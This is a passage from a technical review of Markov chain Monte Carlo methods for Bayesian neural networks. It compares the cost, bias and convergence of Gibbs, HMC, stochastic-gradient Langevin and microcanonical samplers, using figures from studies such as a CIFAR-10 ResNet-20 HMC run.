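Piccioli and colleagues compared their Gibbs sampler with HMC and a Langevin sampler that includes an accept-or-reject test. They made 72 synthetic data sets, each with 2,084 examples and labels from a random "teacher" network of 50 inputs and 10 hidden ReLU units. Each method then sampled the weights of a network of the same shape for up to 5.5 hours on one processor core. They considered a run to have reached equilibrium when its test error merged with that of a chain started at the teacher's weights, a check that only works on synthetic labels.

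The times below are averages over the runs that reached equilibrium, at noise levels that gave the two posteriors similar test errors.

| Sampler | Posterior | Mean time to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | Ordinary network | 130 seconds |
| Langevin | Ordinary network | 2,700 seconds |
| Gibbs | Network with added noise | 3,200 seconds |
| HMC | Network with added noise | 12,500 seconds |

HMC on the ordinary network was about 25 times as fast as Gibbs but reached equilibrium about 20% less often. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that Gibbs is the best choice when reaching equilibrium is essential, but the figures don't quite establish this. HMC could make some 25 attempts from different starting points in the time of one Gibbs run. If its failures were due to chance, at least one attempt would succeed on most data sets, but if HMC fails on certain data sets from every starting point,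 the extra attempts would not help. Each method had only one uninformed start per data set, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

The last two rows show that Gibbs outperformed HMC by a factor of about four on the same posterior. But the added noise made HMC nearly a hundred times slower, so the harder target offsets much of what the Gibbs sampler gains from simple conditionals.

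Gibbs needed no tuning search, whereas for HMC the researchers searched over step sizes and numbers of leapfrog steps again at every noise level. The table leaves that search out. Gibbs did depend on where it started, though. In a separate test at a noise variance of 0.0001, a Gibbs chain that began with every variable at zero reached equilibrium after about 100,000 sweeps, while two chains from random starts got stuck at a higher test error.

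On MNIST, the test error of a network with 12 hidden units levelled off after roughly 500 seconds with all the methods. On a small convolutional network, this took 100 seconds with HMC and Langevin and 800 with Gibbs. Piccioli and colleagues consider the methods comparable in speed overall once they account for tuning.

The noise settings limit what these MNIST runs can show. To match test errors on the convolutional network, the researchers gave Gibbs a noise variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 on every noisy value inside the network. HMC also sampled a softened posterior. By the paper's formula, its settings raised the likelihood to the power 1/4 for the first network and 1/20 for the second. The runs therefore compare speeds on two different, heavily softened posteriors, neither of which is the one Bayes' rule gives for a softmax classifier.

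### The memory for stored activations

Gibbs sampling with added noise has to store every pre-activation and activation for every training example, because the next sweep starts from them. Piccioli and colleagues name this as the main drawback. The memory needed grows quickly in convolutional networks. A layer with 16 channels on a 32 by 32 image has $32\times32\times16=16{,}384$ activations. Over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that makes 819 million activations and as many pre-activations, which together take about 6.6 gigabytes in single precision. The 3 by 3 filters that connect 16 channels to 16 channels have only $3\times3\times16\times16=2{,}304$ weights, which fit in 9 kilobytes. A bow tie network stores three numbers per unit and example (the activation, the gate and $\omega$), though a gate takes only one bit.

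HMC computes the same activations but doesn't need to keep them, because its chain contains only the weights and it can add up its gradient in pieces.

Sharing filters across an image also makes the weights change more slowly. The 144 weights into one output channel ($3\times3\times16$) are the coefficients of a regression with one case for every position in every image, or about 51 million cases. With a noise variance of 0.1 and uncorrelated activations of size 1, each newly sampled weight has a conditional standard deviation of about 0.00004. A random walk with steps of that size would need around 20 million sweeps to cover a distance of 0.2. Larger noise allows larger steps, but it makes the model less like the network that people want to sample.

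Since each update uses only the neighbouring layers, the layers can be spread over several machines to reduce the storage each one needs. The total storage stays the same. For ten layers of the size above, the current state of a single chain would take about 66 gigabytes.

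## What makes sampling expensive in deep convolutional networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the storage problem of the Gibbs samplers, but it takes a lot of computation because it needs many gradients, each calculated over a large amount of data. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) described their CIFAR-10 run in enough detail to separate these two factors.

### The compute ledger of the 2021 study

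Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains on a ResNet-20, which has about 0.27 million weights. Each chain made 50 burn-in trajectories and 240 more whose end points they kept. A trajectory took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and every step used all 40,960 training images, so the total is

$$3\times 290\times 70{,}248\approx 61\text{ million epochs}.$$

| Method | Epochs on CIFAR-10 | Multiple of one training run |
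|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one network | 500 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 50 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, 5 chains | 50,000 | 100 |
| HMC, 3 chains | 61 million | 122,000 |

The HMC run used 512 of Google's TPU chips, while the other methods used eight. One sample took about an hour, so three chains run in parallel would need about 12 days. On the IMDB film reviews, a sample took 105 seconds.

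The source of the factor of 122,000 is easier to see in steps than in epochs. Gradient descent used minibatches of 80 images, or 512 updates per epoch and 256,000 per training run. One HMC sample needs 70,248 steps, only 0.27 times as many as a training run. But each step processes 512 times as many images as a minibatch update, and the study ran 870 trajectories. Multiplying 0.27 by 512 and 870 gives about 122,000. If a leapfrog step could use only 80 images, a sample would take 137 epochs, less than a third of a training run.

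### Why every exact step uses the whole training set

The accept-or-reject test compares the energy at the two ends of a trajectory, and the energy includes a sum over all 40,960 training images. Suppose a trajectory changes the loss on individual images by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01. An estimate of the total change from 80 random images then has a standard error of $40{,}960\times0.01/\sqrt{80}$, or about 46, but the test has to resolve differences of about 1. Reducing the error to 1 would take about 33,000 images, or 80% of the data.

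Gradients along the trajectory must also be accurate, because noise in them pushes the energy at the end point away from its starting value, and the test then rejects the proposal. Izmailov and colleagues cite an argument by Betancourt (2015) that HMC is incompatible with subsampling the data. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) cites a theoretical analysis in which some minibatch schemes gave inexact approximations and minibatches could not greatly speed up convergence. Practical samplers for large networks mostly drop the test and accept some bias. Keeping the test also lowers accuracy on images, because it rules out ordinary data augmentation.

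Adding hardware speeds up sampling only up to a point. Each of the 512 chips handled just 80 images per gradient, and a gradient took about 51 milliseconds. A chain of 290 trajectories needs about 20 million gradient steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. Running many short chains at once takes less time, but every chain needs its own burn-in. Three chains produced the 720 samples with 870 trajectories, whereas 72 chains that each kept ten samples would need 4,320.

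Sommer and Rügamer suggest using Bayesian coresets, small weighted subsets that approximate the full data set, to make full-data samplers practical on larger problems.

### How narrow directions multiply the steps

More data makes each gradient in HMC take longer to compute and narrows the posterior in the directions that the data constrain. The posterior's width in those directions shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and the step size must shrink with it. The widest directions stay about as wide as the prior, so the trajectory can't get any shorter and needs more steps. The compute per trajectory therefore grows roughly as $n^{3/2}$, so a hundred times as much data requires about a thousand times as much compute.

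Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same network on IMDB at six temperatures, choosing a step size for each that kept the acceptance rate close to 100%. Going from $T=1$ to $T=0.1$ in effect counts every review ten times, and they cut the step size from 0.00001 to 0.000001. If the posterior were Gaussian, its widths would have shrunk by a factor of only 3.2. The step sizes were round values from a coarse list, so the factor of ten is approximate, but it suggests that sharpening the posterior can require a larger cut in step size than it would for a Gaussian.

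Gradient descent is affected by the same curvature but tolerates it better. The leapfrog step of 0.0005 that ruined the sampler's predictions corresponds to a learning rate of 0.00000025, and Izmailov and colleagues started their gradient-descent training at almost the same value, 0.0000003. Training works with such steps because it has damping and because the learning rate falls towards zero during the run. The sampler has no damping and its step size does not shrink, and in the main run it needed a step 50 times smaller than 0.0005.

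### How the cost grows with the number of weights

The energy error adds up over all the weights, so a larger network needs smaller steps even if no direction gets narrower. The size of this effect can be worked out for independent Gaussian weights. Let $h=\varepsilon/\sigma$ be the step size relative to a weight's standard deviation, and let $q=w/\sigma$. A leapfrog trajectory changes the energy of that weight by exactly

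$$\Delta=\frac{h^2}{8}\left(q_{\text{end}}^2-q_{\text{start}}^2\right).$$

For the single step from 1 to 1.08 with $h=0.2$, this gives $0.005\times0.1664=0.0008$, the error in the earlier worked example. After a quarter of a cycle, the end point is independent of the start, and $\Delta$ has a variance of about $h^4/16$. The total error over $d$ weights then has a variance of about $dh^4/16$. To keep this variance constant as $d$ grows, $h$ must shrink in proportion to $d^{-1/4}$, so the number of steps grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$.

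Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, proved this rule for independent, identically distributed components, Gaussian or not. The most efficient acceptance rate, 0.651, corresponds to a total variance of about 0.82.

For $d=270{,}000$, the formula gives $h \approx 0.083$, so a quarter-cycle takes 19 steps. Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248. Their step size may have been smaller than necessary, but even the next larger one they tried needed 14,050 steps, over 700 times the figure for independent weights. By this estimate, nearly all of the computation in a trajectory comes from the narrow directions, and very little from the number of weights.

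The growth rates still matter for comparing samplers. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives a rate for the Langevin method with an accept-or-reject test, which falls between those of HMC and random-walk Metropolis. The last column below applies the three rates to a move from the ResNet-20 to a ResNet-18, which has 41 times as many weights (11.2 million) despite the lower number in its name.

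| Sampler | Steps grow as | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | $d^{1/4}$ | 2.5 times |
| Langevin with accept-or-reject | $d^{1/3}$ | 3.5 times |
| Random-walk Metropolis | $d$ | 41 times |

Random-walk Metropolis performs so badly because its step size must shrink as $1/\sqrt d$, and a random walk with steps that small needs on the order of $d$ steps to cover a fixed distance.

The table shows only step counts, but each step also takes more computation on a larger network. If the arithmetic per image grew in proportion to the number of weights, HMC would need about 105 times as much computation on the ResNet-18, and a factor of only 2.5 would come from the sampler.

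Real networks differ from the independent case mainly because the data constrain combinations of weights. If a network's output depends on the product $uv$ of two weights, and the data fix that product to within 0.001 of 1, the plausible settings form a thin curved strip. Near $(1,1)$ the strip is about 0.0007 wide and its narrow direction is diagonal. Near $(10,\,0.1)$ it is about 0.0001 wide and the narrow direction is almost exactly along $v$. A step size that works near $(1,1)$ is therefore about seven times too large near $(10,\,0.1)$. Separate step sizes for $u$ and $v$ don't solve the problem, because the narrow direction changes as the chain moves.

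A full mass matrix, which covers combinations of weights and not just single weights, could correct for correlations that are the same throughout the posterior. For 270,000 weights it would have 73 billion entries and take up about 290 gigabytes, and it still could not correct for correlations that change from one part of the posterior to another.

The $d^{1/4}$ rule could overstate the penalty for extra weights if they add no new narrow directions. In very large networks, many weights keep almost the same distribution as under the prior. These wide directions add almost nothing to the energy error, because each contributes in proportion to $(\varepsilon/\sigma)^4$.

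Sommer and Rügamer are more pessimistic about exact sampling. They argue that in high dimensions the accept-or-reject test often leads to extremely low acceptance rates, which leave a large random error with any realistic amount of compute. They prefer to take small steps and skip the test. The 2021 study did reach a workable acceptance rate on a ResNet-20, but only with tiny steps.

### Separated modes and weight symmetries

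A neural network's posterior has an enormous number of modes, or local peaks of probability, many of which are exact copies of each other. Even a chain that moves efficiently around one mode may never reach the others.

Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. With the hyperbolic tangent, so does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion orderings, and the sign flips multiply that number by 65,536. A ResNet-20 has nine blocks, each with an inner layer of 16, 32 or 64 channels that can be reordered freely. Those reorderings alone give more than $10^{400}$ equivalent settings of the weights.

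According to Papamarkou and colleagues, the consequences for MCMC are low acceptance rates, chains trapped in local modes and time wasted on equivalent solutions. Their chains struggled to converge even for a network of fewer than a hundred weights, on data that no straight line could separate. The shape of the posterior can therefore make convergence difficult even when the network is small.

Exact copies do not harm predictions, but constraining the weights can remove some of them. In *Bayesian neural networks and dimensionality reduction*, Sen, Papamarkou and Dunson (2020) worked with networks whose inputs are unknown. Doubling an unknown input and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so they fixed the length of each input's weight vector at 1. They still concluded that current MCMC methods face fundamental challenges in such networks. Constraints may also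 reduce accuracy. Papamarkou and colleagues cite experiments with gradient-based training in which removing the symmetries lowered accuracy in small, shallow convolutional networks, though not in larger and deeper ones.

Modes that compute different functions are a more serious obstacle. Suppose the lowest pass between two such modes has an average loss only 0.001 per image higher than the modes themselves. Over 40,960 images, that adds 41 to $L$ and lowers the posterior density at the pass by a factor of $e^{41}$, or about $6\times10^{17}$. A chain will practically never cross unless there is an enormous number of such passes. With 1,000 images, the same difference in average loss would add only 1 to $L$, a trivial barrier.

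The evidence on how much energy barriers limit HMC is mixed. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one, and they concluded that the barriers obstruct HMC relatively little. They also plotted the posterior on a two-dimensional slice through the 1st, 51st and 101st samples of a single chain, and the three samples appeared to lie on separate peaks. Since the chain had moved between them, passable routes must exist outside the slice.

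*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports a second analysis of the same three chains. They predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% of the images in some corrupted sets. Accuracy on certain corruptions differed by up to 8% between chains, clearly more than it varied within a chain. If the chains had covered the same distribution, they would differ only by sampling noise, so at least one missed part of it that affects predictions. Exploration was still incomplete after 61 million epochs, although this did little harm on ordinary test images.

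### What theory guarantees

Most proofs that a Markov chain mixes quickly require a log-concave target, meaning a density whose logarithm never curves upward in any direction. Such a density has a single peak and no barriers, and known algorithms can sample from it in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the number of variables. The posterior of a neural network is generally not log-concave.

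No sampler can be fast for every network, data set and temperature unless P equals NP. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) cites several proofs that fitting even a network with one hidden layer perfectly to its training data is NP-hard. A sampler that was fast in every case would also solve this fitting problem, because at a low enough temperature almost all the probability lies on the best-fitting weights. These are worst-case results, and they leave open how hard it is to sample a ResNet's posterior on photographs at $T=1$.

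McDonald and Barron also proved a positive result for networks with $K$ hidden units, $d$ inputs and output $\sum_k c_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ is a smooth activation function. The output weights $c_k$ are fixed at $\pm V/K$, and only the inner weights $w_k$ are unknown. The prior on each $w_k$ is uniform over vectors whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1. For $N$ examples with residuals $r_i$ (the label minus the network's output), the likelihood is $e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i r_i^2}$.

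Move the weights in a direction $u$, with a part $u_k$ for each unit. The second derivative of the log posterior in that direction is

$$-\beta\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_k c_k\psi'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,u_k\cdot x_i\Big)^2+\beta\sum_{i,k} r_i\,c_k\,\psi''(w_k\cdot x_i)\,(u_k\cdot x_i)^2 .$$

The first sum can only make the density more concave, but the second can be positive and create extra peaks. The second sum would be zero if $\psi$ were a straight line, since the model would then be a linear regression.

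Their remedy is to add an auxiliary variable for every example and unit, a noisy copy of the unit's input:

$$\xi_{ik}=w_k\cdot x_i+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }1/\rho .$$

Conditioning on these variables subtracts $\rho\,(u_k\cdot x_i)^2$ from the curvature for each $i$ and $k$. Once $\rho$ is larger than any value of $\beta r_i c_k\psi''$, every term is negative, and the density of the weights given $\xi$ is log-concave. The sampler also needs a draw of $\xi$ itself. McDonald and Barron showed that, after a slight restriction to its likely values, $\xi$ has a log-concave density too, provided that

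$$Kd\ge C(\beta N)^2$$

and that $K$ is not too large. The argument depends on a large $d$, which leaves each weight so little room to vary that the uncertainty remaining once $\xi$ is known is small. One draw of $\xi$ followed by one draw of $w$ then gives an exact sample from the posterior, with none of the back-and-forth of a Gibbs sampler. They call the pairing a log-concave coupling.

The condition is very hard to meet. With labels and $V$ of size 1, the constant $C$ is several hundred. At $\beta=1$, a data set of 1,000 examples would need hundreds of millions of weights, and the limit on $K$ would require over ten million inputs. Repeating the inputs many times can reach that number and leaves the set of possible functions the same, but it changes the prior. A smaller $\beta$ relaxes the condition because it softens the posterior. With $\beta=1/\sqrt N$, the number of weights only has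 to grow in proportion to $N$.

McDonald and Barron concede that they could not combine fast sampling with a guarantee of accurate predictions, and they leave the choice of sampling algorithm to later work. Drawing $\xi$ requires the gradient of its log density, which is an average over the weights given $\xi$, so each step would need its own smaller MCMC run.

In a companion paper, *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024), McDonald and Barron add one hidden unit at a time, fitting each to the residuals left by the earlier ones. They prove log-concavity for Gaussian priors with small enough variance, for any number of inputs. Neither theorem covers several layers, convolutions or trained output weights, so the results give no running time for deep networks. They show only that multimodality need not always make sampling slow.

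### The cost of storing and using the samples

Sampling happens once, but every later prediction also takes more computation. Classifying one photograph with the 720 samples from the CIFAR-10 study takes 720 runs of the network, compared with 50 for the deep ensemble and one for an ordinary network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predicting with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times the computing resources of a single network, even when the work is spread over several processors. They consider this the main practical bottleneck now that sampling itself takes less computation.

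Disk space is a minor problem at this scale. In single precision, one ResNet-20 sample takes 1.1 megabytes, so 720 samples take less than a gigabyte. A thousand samples of an 11.2-million-weight ResNet-18 take 45 gigabytes, which fits easily on a disk but exceeds the memory of many graphics cards. If the samples don't fit in memory, the program has to load them in turns for every batch of inputs.

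The simplest way to reduce the compute needed for prediction is thinning, which means keeping only every tenth sample, for example. Thinning loses less information when neighbouring samples are more similar. Suppose the correlation between successive samples of a predicted probability is 0.9 and decays geometrically with distance. A thousand samples are then equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the hundred left after thinning are equivalent to about 48. Prediction takes a tenth of the compute and loses 8% of the information. If the thousand samples were independent, the same thinning would lose 90% of it.

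The loss from thinning also varies between inputs. On some CIFAR-10 test images, Izmailov and colleagues found that samples from one chain alternated between giving the true class a probability near 1 and near 0. If half the samples give each value, an average over ten independent samples has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.02 for 720. For images on which all the samples agree, one network would be enough. Thinning therefore does the most harm on uncertain inputs, which are the ones for which people want a model average.

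Sommer and Rügamer advise storing most or all samples, except for extremely large networks, and then distilling them into a smaller, more informative set, for example by choosing a subset and weighting its members. The right subset depends on its use, because estimating an average prediction takes fewer samples than accurately estimating a rare outcome. They present distillation as a research direction that still lacks benchmarks and software.

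One could train a single network to reproduce the model average, so that each prediction would again take only one run. Unless this network also learned to output how much the samples disagree, it would return similar probabilities for a photograph on which every sample is uncertain and one on which the samples make confident but conflicting predictions. It would also be reliable only on inputs similar to those used to train it.

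Sampling only part of a network takes less memory and computation. Sommer and Rügamer list an experiment on the language model Llama 3 that sampled 218 million of its 8 billion weights. Each extra sample takes 0.9 gigabytes in single precision, instead of 32 for the full network. The savings in computation are smaller if the sampled weights are early in the network, because every later layer has to run again for each sample. The other 97% of the weights stay at their trained values, so the model average leaves out uncertainty about them.

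## Cheaper samplers: minibatch gradients and trained starting points

Most samplers for large networks compute each gradient on a minibatch, skip the accept-or-reject test, and start from a network that gradient descent has already trained. Together these shortcuts cut the compute from millions of epochs to roughly a hundred per chain. But minibatch noise changes the distribution the chain samples from, and the chains are usually too short to get far from where they started.

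### Adding noise to gradient descent

A minibatch of $B$ out of $n$ examples gives an estimate of the full gradient $\nabla L(w)$:

$$g(w)=\alpha w-\frac nB\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The factor $n/B$ scales the sample up to the size of the data set, so the estimate is right on average. Welling and Teh (2011) turned gradient descent into a sampler by adding Gaussian noise to every step:

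$$w\leftarrow w-\frac h2\,g(w)+\sqrt h\,z,$$

where $z$ holds a fresh standard normal number for each weight. This is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. It is the Langevin method with $\varepsilon^2=h$, a minibatch gradient in place of the exact one, and no accept-or-reject test. Without the last term it is ordinary minibatch training with a learning rate of $h/2$ on the summed loss.

The noise variance has to equal the step size $h$. To see why, take a single weight whose posterior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The exact gradient is $w/\sigma^2$, so each step multiplies the weight by $1-h/2\sigma^2$ and adds noise of variance $h$. The variance $S$ of the weight stops changing when

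$$S=\Big(1-\frac{h}{2\sigma^2}\Big)^2S+h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-h/4\sigma^2}.$$

For small $h$ this is the posterior variance $\sigma^2$. Noise of variance $2h$ would double it, which is the same as sampling at temperature 2.

The random choice of minibatch adds noise of its own. If it gives $g(w)$ a variance of $V$, each step picks up an extra variance of $h^2V/4$, and the result becomes

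$$S=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+hV/4}{1-h/4\sigma^2}.$$

Halving the step size halves the variance of the injected noise but quarters that of the minibatch noise, so the injected noise dominates once $h$ is well below $4/V$. For example, with 50,000 images, minibatches of 100, and a standard deviation of 0.01 between images in the gradient for one weight, $V=50{,}000^2\times0.01^2/100=2{,}500$. The two variances are then equal at $h=0.0016$, and at $h=0.000016$ the minibatch variance is 1% of the injected variance.

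### The bias that remains

The denominator in the formula for $S$ comes from moving in finite steps, an error that an accept-or-reject test would correct. The numerator comes from the minibatches and is usually a much larger source of error. In a model that fits the data well, the variance of the per-example gradients roughly equals the curvature each example adds to the loss. In a direction that the data constrain, $V$ is therefore about $n/(B\sigma^2)$, so the minibatch term $hV/4$ is about $n/B$ times the finite-step term $h/(4\sigma^2)$.

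With 500 minibatches per epoch, keeping the variance within 10% of its correct value requires an $h$ of about $0.0008\sigma^2$. At that step size, the chain takes 2,500 steps, or five epochs, to decorrelate in that direction. In a direction 100 times as wide, it takes 10,000 times as many steps, or 50,000 epochs.

Welling and Teh address the bias by shrinking the step size during the run. The bias disappears in the long run if the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. However, the sampler then moves very slowly. If step number $t$ has size $h_1/t$, a million steps add up to only about 14 steps of the original size. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* that practitioners therefore often keep the step size constant and accept the bias. Their paper introduces a software library for this kind of sampling.

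*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) treats this algorithm as the simplest member of a family whose main refinements are momentum, separate scaling for each weight and cyclical step sizes.

### Why minibatches spoil a Hamiltonian trajectory

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the random walk of Langevin dynamics by keeping its direction over many steps. As Betancourt warned, though, HMC fails with minibatch gradients because gradient noise changes the energy along the path.

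If each leapfrog step uses a new random minibatch, it adds noise of variance $\varepsilon^2V$ to each weight's momentum, which raises that weight's kinetic energy by $\varepsilon^2V/2$ on average. Nothing in the motion removes this energy, so over a trajectory of length $\tau$ the total rise for $d$ weights is about $d\,\tau\,\varepsilon V/2$.

The CIFAR-10 run of Izmailov and colleagues sampled 270,000 weights with a trajectory length of 0.70 and steps of 0.00001. If it had used minibatches of 80 of its 40,960 images, and per-image gradients again had a standard deviation of 0.01, $V$ would be about 2,100 and the energy would rise by about 2,000 per trajectory, so the sampler would reject every proposal. Keeping the rise near 1 would take steps 2,000 times smaller, and so 2,000 times as many gradients per trajectory, which outweighs the 512-fold reduction in computation per gradient.

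### Momentum with friction

Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) solved the heating problem by adding friction. Their method, stochastic-gradient HMC, drops the accept-or-reject test and updates a velocity $v$:

$$v\leftarrow\mu v-\eta\,g(w)+\sqrt{2(1-\mu)\eta}\;z,\qquad w\leftarrow w+v.$$

Without the noise term, this is gradient descent with momentum $\mu$ and learning rate $\eta$. Friction removes a fraction $1-\mu$ of the velocity at each step, and the noise replaces the lost energy.

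Minibatch noise adds a variance of $\eta^2V$ to each velocity update, so the chain runs at a temperature of about

$$1+\frac{\eta V}{2(1-\mu)}$$

instead of 1. With $\mu=0.9$, $V=2{,}500$ and a learning rate of 0.1 on the average loss of 50,000 images ($\eta=0.000002$), the temperature is 1.025, an error few people would worry about. But for a weight whose per-image gradients vary ten times as much, $V$ is a hundred times as large and the temperature is 3.5. Chen and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of the minibatch noise from the injected noise, which requires knowing $V$ for every weight.

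### Thermostats and separate step sizes

A thermostat corrects for minibatch noise without an estimate of it. In the version that Ding and colleagues published in 2014, the friction $\xi$ is itself a variable. With unit masses, steps of size $\varepsilon$ and momentum $p$ over $d$ weights, it changes by

$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\lVert p\rVert^2}{d}-1\Big).$$

At the right temperature, the average squared momentum is 1. If minibatch noise has raised it to 1.2, the friction grows by $0.2\varepsilon$ per step until the excess is gone. However, a single friction value can only correct the average, so weights with noisy gradients stay too hot and the others become too cold.

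Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, adapted the momentum and noise separately for each parameter update. They sampled the weights of a ResNet without batch normalisation on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The sampler had higher accuracy and test log-likelihood than their gradient-trained baseline, an early sign that sampling could work at this scale.

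Another common refinement gives each weight its own step size, based on a running estimate of how large its gradients are, as the RMSprop optimiser does. Springenberg and colleagues added this to stochastic-gradient HMC in 2016. It became the usual baseline for newer samplers, including the one in Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*

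### Cyclical step sizes

Small steps keep the bias low but leave the chain near one mode. Zhang and colleagues (2020) alternate between large and small steps. If $r$ is the fraction of the current cycle already completed, the step size is

$$h=\frac{h_0}{2}\big(1+\cos\pi r\big).$$

The step size starts at $h_0$, falls to half of that midway through the cycle and almost to zero by the end, then returns to $h_0$ for the next cycle. The large steps carry the chain to a new region, and the program saves samples only during the small steps.

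How often a mode appears in the final average then depends on where the large steps leave the chain, much as a deep ensemble depends on its random starts. The schedule also needs tuning. When Sommer, Diao and colleagues used it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, runs with a peak step size of 0.000005 or more diverged. Lowering the peak from 0.000001 to 0.00000005 worsened the log predictive density from −0.78 to −0.94.

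### Ordering the minibatches

If the sampler shuffles the data and uses each minibatch once per pass, instead of drawing minibatches independently, the gradient errors nearly cancel over the pass because the minibatch gradients add up to the full gradient. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, go through the minibatches in order and then in reverse, as Cobb and Jalaian did for HMC, but without an accept-or-reject test.

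Their sampler, SMS-UBU, simulates motion with friction $\gamma$ and random kicks. Each step of size $h$ has three parts:

1. Move the weights for a time $h/2$ under friction and noise alone, ignoring the loss. This motion has an exact solution, in which the velocity shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\gamma h/2}$ and gains noise of variance $1-e^{-\gamma h}$.
2. Change the velocity by $-h\,g(w)$, using the next minibatch.
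3. Repeat part 1 with fresh noise.

Paulin and colleagues proved that, for log-concave targets, the bias of this scheme is at most proportional to $h^2\sqrt d$, so halving the step size cuts this bound to a quarter. With independent minibatches, the bias is generally proportional to $h$ and only halves. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, simple shuffling without the reverse pass did about as well, so drawing minibatches without replacement may provide much of the practical gain.

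They also compared SMS-UBU with a version that keeps the accept-or-reject test, using a softmax classifier without hidden layers on FashionMNIST. The version with the test needed steps of 0.00001 to reach an acceptance rate of 84%. SMS-UBU gave practically the same calibration with steps 100 times as large.

### Starting a chain at each trained network

A chain started from random weights spends much of its time descending to a region of low loss, which optimisers do faster. The usual practice since about 2024 is therefore to train a deep ensemble and continue each member as a Markov chain. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) uses this approach, called a Bayesian deep ensemble. The model average includes every sample from every chain.

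Sommer and Rügamer illustrate the benefit on a small regression task, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units each. One chain of 1,000 samples matched the log predictive density of 35 separately trained networks. Even on ten processor cores, training those networks took longer than running the chain.

Duffield and colleagues tested a related scheme on the IMDB film reviews, using a network with 2.7 million weights. They ran 35 chains of stochastic-gradient HMC from different random starts for 30 epochs each, kept only the last state of each chain, and averaged groups of 15. The test loss was slightly lower than with 27 samples from one chain of 60 epochs. Lowering the temperature, which makes the procedure more like an ordinary deep ensemble, made the results worse, so the injected noise itself was useful, though the advantage was small.

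Paulin and colleagues prepare their starting points more carefully. In their main experiments, each member of the ensemble goes through these steps:

1. Train the network for 15 epochs with Adam, a standard optimiser, while reducing the learning rate.
2. Train for five more epochs at a fixed learning rate and average the weights along the way. Such averages tend to lie in flat regions, where larger sampling steps are stable.
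3. Run SMS-UBU from the averaged weights $w^*$ for 40 epochs and discard the first ten.

The chain in step 3 does not sample the ordinary posterior. It uses the loss

$$L^*(w)=L(w)+\frac{\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2}{2\rho^2},\qquad \rho=0.14,$$

which penalises distance from the starting point, and the weights also bounce off the walls of a box around $w^*$. Across 64 runs on clothing images, celebrity photographs and chest X-rays, these chains gave slightly better accuracy and clearly better calibration than ensembles of the same number of trained networks.

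*Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (Millard, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find good regions with little computation and no prior training. The method draws a population of networks from the prior, moves each one with three leapfrog steps per iteration, and reweights the population by how well each network fits the data. Copies of better-fitting networks replace those with low importance weights. The sampler used minibatches of 500 images for the first 90% of the 200 iterations and the full data set after that. On FashionMNIST, a network with 96,658 weights reached 89.62% accuracy in 1,532 seconds, compared with 89.60% in 10,865 seconds when every iteration used all the data. With small minibatches throughout, accuracy was 88.09%, so the short full-data phase recovered the lost accuracy.

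### Microcanonical Langevin dynamics

HMC lets the speed of the weights vary. Microcanonical samplers keep the speed at exactly 1, and the gradient only turns the direction of travel $u$:

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Big(-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{d-1}\,dt+\nu\,dW\Big).$$

The matrix $I-uu^\top$ removes any component along $u$, which keeps the length of $u$ at 1. The last term randomly changes the direction of $u$, with strength $\nu$. The equations come from a physical system with a fixed total energy, chosen so that the positions on its energy surface follow the posterior.

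The standard normal distribution shows why this works. Its loss gradient is $\nabla L(w)=w$, so when the weights move perpendicular to $w$, their direction turns inwards at a rate of $\lVert w\rVert/(d-1)$. A circular orbit of radius $r$ at speed 1 requires a rate of $1/r$. These rates are equal when $r=\sqrt{d-1}$, which is almost exactly where typical draws lie, so the sampler can circle there without random changes of speed.

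Random turning does not disturb the stationary distribution, so the sampler needs no friction to balance it. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) combined these dynamics with trained starting points in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*. Their method, MILE, computes every gradient on the full data set, which limits it to small problems.

### Using minibatch noise as the random force

If random turning is harmless, the noise in minibatch gradients might be able to supply it. Sommer, Diao and colleagues tested this by replacing the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and removing the injected noise. They proved that, in the limit of small steps, the sampler keeps the correct distribution if the minibatch noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise the noise produces a systematic drift.

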